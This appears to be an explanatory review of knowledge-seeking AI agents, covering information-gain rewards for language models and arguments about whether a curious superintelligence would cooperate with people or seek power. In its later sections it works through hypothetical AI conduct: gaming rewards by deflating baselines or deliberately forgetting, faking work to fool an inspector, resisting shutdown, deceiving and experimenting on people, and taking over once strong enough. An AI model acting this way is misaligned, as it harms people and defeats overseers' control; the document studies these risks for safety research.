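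Across 26 pairings of an agent with a game, information gain correlated more strongly with similarity to human players (0.79) than the game's score did (0.67). The correlation between information gain and the score was 0.49. Matusch and colleagues suggest that goals like information gain may be useful for designing agents that behave like people.

The measure of similarity to human players is narrow, however. It compares the set of images an agent saw with the set that human players saw, after shrinking each image to 8 × 8 pixels with four levels of brightness. An agent that travels widely through a game will see more of the images people saw, whether or not it acts as they do. The measure doesn't compare actions, so it provides no evidence about whether a curious agent would treat anyone well.

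The estimate of information gain was also designed for nearly deterministic games. It counts each distinct transition once, so a screen of random images would seem to provide new knowledge as long as new images kept coming. In nearly deterministic games, information gain and the entropy of the agent's inputs should largely agree, and Matusch and colleagues found a strong correlation between them.

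### Language models rewarded for information

Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026) applied information gain to language models in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, training them to answer questions by searching for documents. The model's uncertainty is about the answer rather than about which environment it is in.

To estimate it, the model writes 12 answers without the retrieved text and 12 with it. Another program groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein". The probabilities of the groups are used to represent the model's beliefs, and the fall in their entropy is the natural measure of what the search achieved.

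Hu and colleagues saw that this measure can reward a model for becoming confidently wrong. Suppose the model starts with four equally likely answers, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. It then reads a misleading page that leaves it 97% sure of one wrong answer, with 1% on each of the other three. The entropy falls to 0.24 bits, so the model scores a gain of 1.76 bits.

A model trained on this reward could therefore benefit from seeking out persuasive sources, whether or not they were accurate. An ideal Bayesian agent could not expect to gain from a source it knew to be unreliable, but language models do not follow Bayes' rule exactly.

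Hu and colleagues avoided the problem by training with known correct answers. If p is the model's probability for the correct answer, the reward for a search is

$$r=\log p(\text{with the retrieved text})-\log p(\text{without it}).$$

In the example, the probability of the correct answer falls from 25% to 1%, so the model's reward is −4.64 if the logarithm is in base 2. The model now loses reward when a page leads it away from the truth, however confident it becomes.

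During training, the model also earned 1 point for a correct final answer, and Hu and colleagues varied the weight λ on the information reward. These are the average accuracies of a model with 3 billion parameters on seven sets of questions.

| λ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 29.9% | 32.7% | 31.5% | 34.6% | 30.4% | 32.0% |

Every positive weight on the information reward did better than a weight of zero. Hu and colleagues conclude that 0.6 is the right balance and that too much emphasis on information does harm. But the figures rise and fall irregularly, and they compared the weights on the same benchmarks they used for their main results, so the best figure is probably partly due to chance.

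On a separate benchmark of long searches, accuracy was 30.0%, up from 26.5% with an earlier method, and a score for being led astray fell from 0.364 to 0.337. The improvement is small and provides only indirect evidence about deliberately misleading sources.

#### Ways to game the reward

The correct-answer reward still leaves possible loopholes, because the same model performs the searches and supplies the probabilities that determine its reward. It might raise its score by lowering its probability for the correct answer when it has no retrieved text, much as a student might do badly on a first test to show more improvement on the next. The training method weakens this incentive by comparing several attempts at the same question, since a low starting point shared by all the attempts gives none of them an advantage.

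The program that groups the answers is another potential weakness. If it wrongly treats a vague answer as equivalent to the correct one, a model could learn to give vague answers, although the reward for an exact final answer would limit the benefit of doing so. For their main experiments, Hu and colleagues report accuracy but not whether the trained models exploited either weakness.

The more basic limitation is that the reward depends on a teacher supplying the correct answer to every training question, whereas Orseau wanted a knowledge-seeking agent to do without a teacher. The model is also a reward maximiser, so it has the usual incentives to tamper with its reward if it can. Success with this method therefore shows that information gain is useful for training, but not whether an agent that pursued knowledge for its own sake would be safe.

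Open-ended exploration has no known correct answers to score an agent against. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, proposes rewarding an agent when learning improves its predictions, minus penalties for observing, acting, computing and remembering. The improvement from an update is the old model's error on a stretch of observations minus the new model's error on the same stretch. Random pictures earn the agent little reward, as they do under Schmidhuber's reward for improvement.

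An agent that can alter its own memory might exploit this reward in a different way, by forgetting something while observing an unrelated part of the world, where forgetting would not increase its error. It could then return, relearn the same thing and earn the reward again. An agent could also do this if the environment erased its memory, as in the earlier lamp example. Csaky's paper is a research agenda that sets out hypotheses and what evidence would count against them, and the experiments it describes are still plans.

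### Testing the safety claims

The experiments described here directly test only one of the safety claims made for knowledge-seeking agents, that KL-KSA resists noise. The results with the noisy tile clearly support that claim in a small world where the agent's hypotheses include the true one. The results with the random rooms support a similar claim for simpler agents that seek information gain.

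None of these experiments gives a knowledge-seeker a delusion box that can rewrite its inputs. Aslanides's thesis includes a wireheading demonstration, but only with the reward maximiser. The 2017 paper has no such test, and the AIXIjs experiments on corrupted rewards use only reward-based agents. Ring and Orseau's best-known claim about knowledge-seekers therefore still rests on their argument.

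*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* notes that the knowledge-seekers differ from the Bayesian reward maximiser only in their utility functions, so a designer could run a first test of one in the wireheading maze with little new code. With the fixed-maze model, a knowledge-seeker needs accurate rewards to find the dispenser. If it knows that the self-modification tile would overwrite those rewards, it should stay away from the tile until its search is over. After that, it would have no reason to avoid the tile or seek it out. If it didn't know what the tile did, it might step on it to find out.

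That result would follow almost directly from the definitions, as it did for the reward maximiser. A harder test would give the agent limited computing power and a box displaying the output of a pseudorandom generator, to see whether the agent ever stopped watching. This would address the main doubt about whether Orseau's argument applies to agents that engineers can build.

The claims about traps and irreversible change have little more experimental support. The Mentee experiment contained real traps but no pure knowledge-seeker. The published settings for tests of Inq, on a web page called *Roger the robot*, list only BayesExp and Thompson sampling for comparison, which also pursue reward. The sink rooms of Gruaz and colleagues are the closest thing to a trap that an information-seeker faced in these comparisons, and it often fell into them. None of the experiments gave a knowledge-seeker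 an off switch or had it interact with a person whose interests conflicted with its own.

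## 2011–2026: whether such an agent would cooperate with people or seek power

Nobody has tested how a knowledge-seeking agent would treat people, so the question rests on argument. Ring and Orseau concluded that such an agent might suit general AI best because it would not deceive itself. They did not discuss what it might do to anyone else, and Orseau did not raise the subject with MIRI either. Orseau gave the agent one goal, "to entirely explore its world in an optimal way", and people matter to that goal only as part of the world.

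### The case for a friendly explorer

Others have argued that curiosity would make a machine friendly. Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose curious machines date from 1991, has said in talks and interviews that advanced versions would be fascinated by life and by their origins in human civilisation, at least until they fully understood them. They would therefore have a reason to protect both.

Elon Musk made a similar argument in July 2023, when he founded the AI company xAI. *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (Shin, 2023) reports his view that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". Musk said that "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" to a superintelligence, and that all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system together are probably less interesting. *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), by the blogger Scott Alexander of Astral Codex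 Ten, quotes Musk's reasons for preferring this to programming morality into an AI. One is that somebody would have to decide whose morality to use. The other is that a machine taught to be good might flip into its opposite, which is known as the Waluigi effect.

Four months later xAI released its first product, Grok, a chatbot that the company said had "a rebellious streak". Fortune's *xAI’s ‘rebellious’ Grok chatbot may amuse Elon Musk and his fans* (2023) described this as a strange first demonstration of safe AI. Grok is a language model that answers its users' questions, so its behaviour is poor evidence of how an agent whose only goal is to learn would behave.

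Musk still recommended curiosity in an October 2026 interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, translated into Chinese in 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). He doubted that people could control an AI a million times more intelligent than they are, and wanted developers to instil truth-seeking and curiosity so that it would value human civilisation as a product of evolution worth studying. The AI would then treat people much as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without ruling them. In a 1 December interview, which 虎嗅网 (2026) translated under the same title, Musk suggested a different goal, maximising the overall freedom of action of all humanity. That goal refers to people directly, so an AI could not meet it by learning about them.

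Grok now belongs to SpaceX, another of Musk's companies. Hong (2026) reports in *'It will inherit your thoughts'* that Grok trains on company data and that Musk asked employees to think of themselves as its "parents". In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) says that xAI's former safety team has left and that Musk's answer was that safety is everyone's job. Mowshowitz also reads Musk as having become less concerned about whether humans survive, provided that the AIs are conscious and intelligent.

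Neither Schmidhuber nor Musk was writing about Orseau's agent, but their argument carries over to it, and trade adds a further reason for optimism:

- People are among the most complex things in the agent's world, so it can learn a great deal from them.
- It would learn less from them if they were dead, damaged or captive, so it has a reason to leave them alone.
- People know things that the agent does not, and they will share them in exchange for something they want.

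### Experiments and confinement also yield information

Alexander's short answer to Musk on Astral Codex Ten is that scientists are curious about fruit flies too, and their curiosity usually harms the flies. An AI might find suffering more interesting than flourishing, or it might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Shin has a similar worry and recalls a 1967 short story in which a supercomputer destroys humanity but keeps five survivors to torment.

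The mathematics supports Alexander, because interfering with people often reveals more than watching them. An agent may want to know whether poor sleep makes people ill or illness makes them sleep poorly. If both theories fit everything it has seen and will see in ordinary life, further watching yields no information, but keeping a random half of a village awake would settle it. If the agent considers the theories equally likely, the experiment would yield 1 bit of information, and the agent's utility function has no term for the harm.

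Confinement also helps the agent by removing the disturbances of ordinary life that can distort an experiment. If these disturbances reverse the result one time in four, a test between two equally likely theories yields only 0.19 bits of information. If the agent can remove them by locking the subject in a laboratory, the same test yields a full bit.

The agent may also have a reason to lie, since people can behave differently when they know the purpose of an experiment. Seeking the truth, which Musk pairs with curiosity, does not require an agent to tell people the truth.

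A defender could reply that captives can't show how a free society works. That gives the agent a good reason to leave some society undisturbed, as in Musk's nature reserve, but a weaker reason to leave everyone undisturbed, because it might learn the same things from a sample and could use the remaining people for experiments. People in a reserve would also have only limited freedom, since the keepers would decide its boundaries and how long it lasts.

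### When people stop being interesting

An agent can also lose interest in people, as a patient agent did with the forest it studied before dismantling it. Schmidhuber allows for this when he says the fascination will last at least until the machines understand life. Alexander gives the example of scientists who built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats, learned what happened, and went back to testing how long rats would swim before they drowned. He suggests that after a thousand years of studying human flourishing, an AI might find intelligent lizard-people more interesting and replace humanity with them.

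People never stop producing new inventions, jokes and works of art, which might keep a knowledge-seeking agent interested in them. This reason is weaker for KL-KSA, the version of the agent that ignores noise. If it has learned that 60% of people in a town choose tea, and believes that chance decides each choice, it gains nothing by finding out what a particular person drinks. The same can be true of a person's whole life once the agent knows the general laws of human behaviour. Ignoring noise stops the agent from watching television forever, but it also weakens its interest in individuals.

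On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporise the originals and study the scans in simplified simulations that need little computing power. Orseau's ideal agent would not need the simulations, because it has unlimited computing power and can already work out what every hypothesis implies. It might still want the scans, and it would need the living originals only while it could learn something from them that it could not learn from the scans. An agent with limited computing power could also learn from the simulations, and might find that they take fewer resources than looking after real people.

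### A slightly wrong kind of curiosity

Alexander's other main objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI exactly the goal they have in mind. Developers train AIs by rewarding some behaviour and punishing other behaviour, and many different goals fit the same rewards. An AI that earned reward for curiosity might explore ruined Mayan cities in Guatemala and send probes to the moons of Neptune, and so pass every test. It might nevertheless have acquired one of these goals:

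- It wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it is powerful enough it empties the solar system, because it can be certain about empty space.
- It is curious only about things that already exist. It forbids people to have children, who would make the world more complicated.
- It seeks complexity in a technical sense. It replaces people with random noise, which is more complex.

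KL-KSA has none of these goals, because it values neither noise nor a future that is merely easy to predict. A child whose behaviour it can't yet predict is a possible source of information, so the agent has no reason to forbid births to keep the world simple.

But a formula protects people from these mistakes only if engineers can build a machine that follows it. A neural network trained with a curiosity bonus has been rewarded for learning, but it may not value learning. Alexander adds that curiosity would be an especially bad goal to get slightly wrong, because some of the most similar goals involve vivisection. He sees little evidence for the Waluigi effect, but if it were real, a curiosity goal would not prevent it, and a curious AI could flip into one that hated complexity and replaced cities with moon dust.

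### Trade or control

People can offer the agent answers, samples and access to instruments, and ask for something in return. Whether the agent accepts depends on what it could get by force.

In an invented example, trading with people yields 5 bits a day. The agent could instead take control of their laboratories and records. This would take 30 days, during which it would learn nothing, and would then yield 8 bits a day. Over T days, trade yields 5T bits and control yields 8(T − 30). The totals are equal when

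$$5T=8(T-30),\quad\text{that is, when}\quad T=80.$$

An agent that looks 60 days ahead expects 300 bits from trade and 240 from control, so it trades. One that looks a year ahead expects 1,825 bits from trade and 2,680 from control, so it takes over. If the agent has no fixed horizon but discounts later information, it takes over when the value of information takes more than about 44 days to halve.

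The earlier button and forest examples favour a patient agent, because it is less likely to rush into a trap or destroy something it could go on studying. But a patient agent is also more willing to accept the losses involved in a takeover, so designers can't make a knowledge-seeker safe simply by lengthening or shortening its horizon.

The balance of power matters just as much. If a takeover has a 70% chance of success and failure would leave the agent with nothing, the break-even horizon rises from 80 days to 280. If the chance is below 62.5%, trade is better over any horizon. But if a more capable agent could take over with certainty in three days, takeover would be better over any horizon longer than eight days. An agent might therefore trade peacefully for years and then stop once it was strong enough to take over, without any change in its goal.

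The best reply is that control might yield fewer than 8 bits a day, because frightened or captive people may make fewer discoveries than free people. If it yielded only 4, the agent would prefer trade no matter how far ahead it planned or how strong it became. So people are safest while they can produce knowledge that the agent can't get without their willing help. That protection could weaken as the agent learned to do its own research, and it doesn't cover what people have already written down, which the agent can simply copy.

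### Why learning calls for resources

The agent might also seek power for reasons that have little to do with people. More sensors let it observe more, more energy lets it run more experiments, and more computing power lets a real agent draw more from its data. Extra equipment never lowers the information an ideal agent can expect to gain, because the agent can leave it unused, but acquiring it takes time.

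Suppose an agent has one laboratory that yields 1 bit a day. It can stop experimenting and build instead, which doubles the number of laboratories every 30 days. If it plans 100 days ahead, its best plan is to build for 60 days and then use four laboratories for 40 days, which yields 160 bits. If it plans 365 days ahead, its best plan is to build for 330 days and then use 2,048 laboratories for 35 days, which yields 71,680 bits. If it makes a new year-long plan every day, the best first step is always to build, so it doesn't experiment until it runs out of materials.

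These calculations assume that there is always more to learn. If only 1,000 bits remained, four laboratories could collect them all within the year, and the agent would gain nothing by building more. A knowledge-seeker with finite uncertainty therefore has a limit on how much it can gain, unlike an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible. In a world as complicated as ours, that limit might be too high to protect anyone.

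Land, energy and metals used for laboratories are not available for farms and houses. The agent would consider people's needs only to the extent that meeting them helped it learn.

### The claim that curiosity is a drive for power

In the laboratory example, power is a means to knowledge. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, make the stronger claim that power-seeking also follows directly from an agent's inner drive to explore. They warn that this applies even to an AI scientist that pursues truth "purely out of intellectual curiosity". They support the claim with a derivation, and their paper contains no experiments.

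Hayashi and Takahashi study Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan. Self-AIXI keeps a weighted mixture of policies, ζ, and the form they use has an extra term, with weight λ, that compares ζ with the optimal policy π*. They relate this term to empowerment, the largest mutual information an agent can create between its actions and the states that follow. An agent with eight buttons that reliably produce eight different results has an empowerment of 3 bits, and one whose buttons do nothing has zero.

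Empowerment is hard to compute, so researchers use an estimate called variational empowerment. Hayashi and Takahashi write it as

$$\text{variational empowerment}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_i\,\|\,\zeta_i)\Big]+\text{empowerment}.$$

The first term on the right is never positive. As Self-AIXI learns, ζ approaches π* and this term rises to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that the agent ends up maximising empowerment.

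That conclusion does not follow, because the first term can reach zero without the agent moving to a situation with more empowerment. The estimate then simply equals the true empowerment of the agent's current situation. For example, if an agent is in a cell where it can take only one action, its own policy and the optimal policy both choose that action with certainty, so the divergence between them is zero. Variational empowerment is then at its maximum for that cell, but that maximum is zero because the agent controls nothing.

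The derivation has other weak points:

- It treats two different probabilities as the same. Empowerment requires the probability that an agent took certain actions, given what happened afterwards. A policy gives the probability that it will take an action, given what has happened so far.
- The extra term is optional. Setting λ to zero gives back the original Self-AIXI, and the result about power then has nothing to act on.
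- The sign is doubtful. The rule subtracts λ ln(π*/ζ) from the value of each action. If two actions look equally good, the optimal policy takes the first 90% of the time and ζ takes each half the time, the first action loses 0.59λ and the second gains 1.61λ. A positive λ thus pushes the agent away from the optimal policy. The paper's appendix makes λ positive in one place and negative in another.

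Even a sound derivation would not apply to a pure knowledge-seeker, because Self-AIXI maximises reward, and empowerment is different from information gain. An agent with eight buttons whose effects it already knows has 3 bits of empowerment but nothing to learn from pressing them. An agent looking through a fixed telescope has no control over what it sees, but may learn 10 bits in a night. KL-KSA would choose the telescope over the buttons, unlike an agent that maximised empowerment.

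Hayashi and Takahashi illustrate their claim with an agent that must choose between a region with many possible actions and one with few, when both give the same immediate reward. An agent that seeks empowerment prefers the first, but only because the example gives it that preference. Their warning about the AI scientist may still be correct, but the laboratory example supports it better than their equations do, through the ordinary argument that power is useful.

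### Do most agents seek power?

A goal is instrumentally convergent if pursuing it would help agents achieve a wide range of final goals. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks whether power is such a goal. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about, then considers an agent that maximises expected utility but has an unknown utility function.

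If one situation offers such an agent everything that another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first extends the range of options in every direction, the agent almost certainly chooses it. Survival usually counts as power in this sense, because an agent that survives can generally still choose to do nothing. Free information also counts, because an agent can ignore what it learns and act as it would have anyway. Information is therefore useful to most agents as a means to their goals, and for a knowledge-seeking agent it is also the goal itself.

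Most real choices involve tradeoffs, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can predict what every kind of agent will choose in such cases. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and one option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another option lets it raise the probability of any one to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers the first option, because it can rule out the bad outcome. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second, because it gives that outcome a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/3.

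Knowledge-seekers can also differ greatly in the risks they would take for power. Suppose that, in a deterministic world, a safe plan would give an agent 10 bits, while a takeover would give it 1,000 bits if it succeeded but only 1 bit if it failed. Shannon-KSA, which values every bit equally, attempts the takeover unless the probability of failure is above about 99%. Square-KSA gains almost nothing from bits beyond the first ten, so it declines even if the probability of failure is only 5%. However, Square-KSA is also vulnerable to noise, and KL-KSA values bits as Shannon-KSA does.

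Tarsney thinks the idea that agents seek power is more useful for predicting behaviour when an agent has a good chance of nearly absolute power, meaning that it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would find this tempting unless their prospects were already very good or the downsides were very large. The idea is less useful in a world of many rivals, where no agent can hope for that much power.

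An agent can also seek power without taking it from others. In Tarsney's example, each of several friends ordering a pizza has absolute power over the order, because the others would defer to any choice of topping. Knowledge is similarly easy to share, since one agent can learn a fact without stopping another from learning it. Two knowledge-seekers could both benefit from exchanging all their results, but they would still compete for the energy and materials needed to produce new ones.

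Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more sceptical. He argues that to show AI threatens humanity, one must show that many agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity, not just that power is useful. Money would help most people, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about fairness, the law and the welfare of others.

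The best-known formal argument on the other side is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Roughly, if one choice keeps open a copy of every option that another does, the first is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of an agent's rewards. Since shutdown leaves an agent only one state to be in, most rearrangements favour avoiding it. Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. The theorem's reasoning would also imply that most agents could be lured into "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that they could never leave.

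These objections give little reassurance about a pure knowledge-seeker, because its goal is known and nobody has to guess it by counting rearrangements. It would avoid Dreamland, since counting sheep teaches it nothing. It also lacks the scruples that keep people from robbing banks. Thorstad doubts that developers would build agents that gave human disempowerment far too little weight, but a pure knowledge-seeker would give it weight only if it affected learning.

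The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so it can test more treatments. In the paper, Thorstad put this idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which refused and gave sensible moral reasons. A knowledge-seeker could learn to predict those reasons perfectly, as facts about how people think, without acting on them.

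Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's more hopeful point that disempowering people might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. For a knowledge-seeker, this is again the case for trade, which holds as long as it can learn more from free people than by controlling them.

### Nobody can give it a job

A knowledge-seeker that harmed no one could still be useless, because its goal does not include following instructions. Operators can tie a reward maximiser's reward to a task and change the task later. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander asks how a maximally curious AI would do office work, and what would happen if people asked it to help make later AIs safe. It might find insects more interesting, or be just as interested in how to make those AIs unsafe. Alexander would rather build an AI that follows orders, since its owner could order it to be curious and tell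 it to stop if it began vivisecting people. An AI built to be curious above all would have no reason to obey, and if it could still learn, it would also have reason to resist shutdown.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* observes that AIXI, which maximises reward, also "cannot be made to solve arbitrary tasks", because it eventually takes over its reward signal. Before it can do that, its operators can get useful work from it, whereas a pure knowledge-seeker works for them only when the work happens to be informative.

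The operators could offer the agent information in exchange for work. If a day of useful work means forgoing 5 bits that the agent could have learned elsewhere, a sealed archive that would give it 10 bits is enough to make the work worthwhile. But the operators would need a new archive for every job, and would have to keep the agent ignorant of its contents until the job was done. If the agent could break the seal in half a day, it would get the same 10 bits and have the other half of the day for its own experiments. And if a person or program inspected the work before releasing the archive, the agent, though unable to fake the knowledge it receives, would have a reason to fake the work whenever fooling the inspector was quicker than doing the job.
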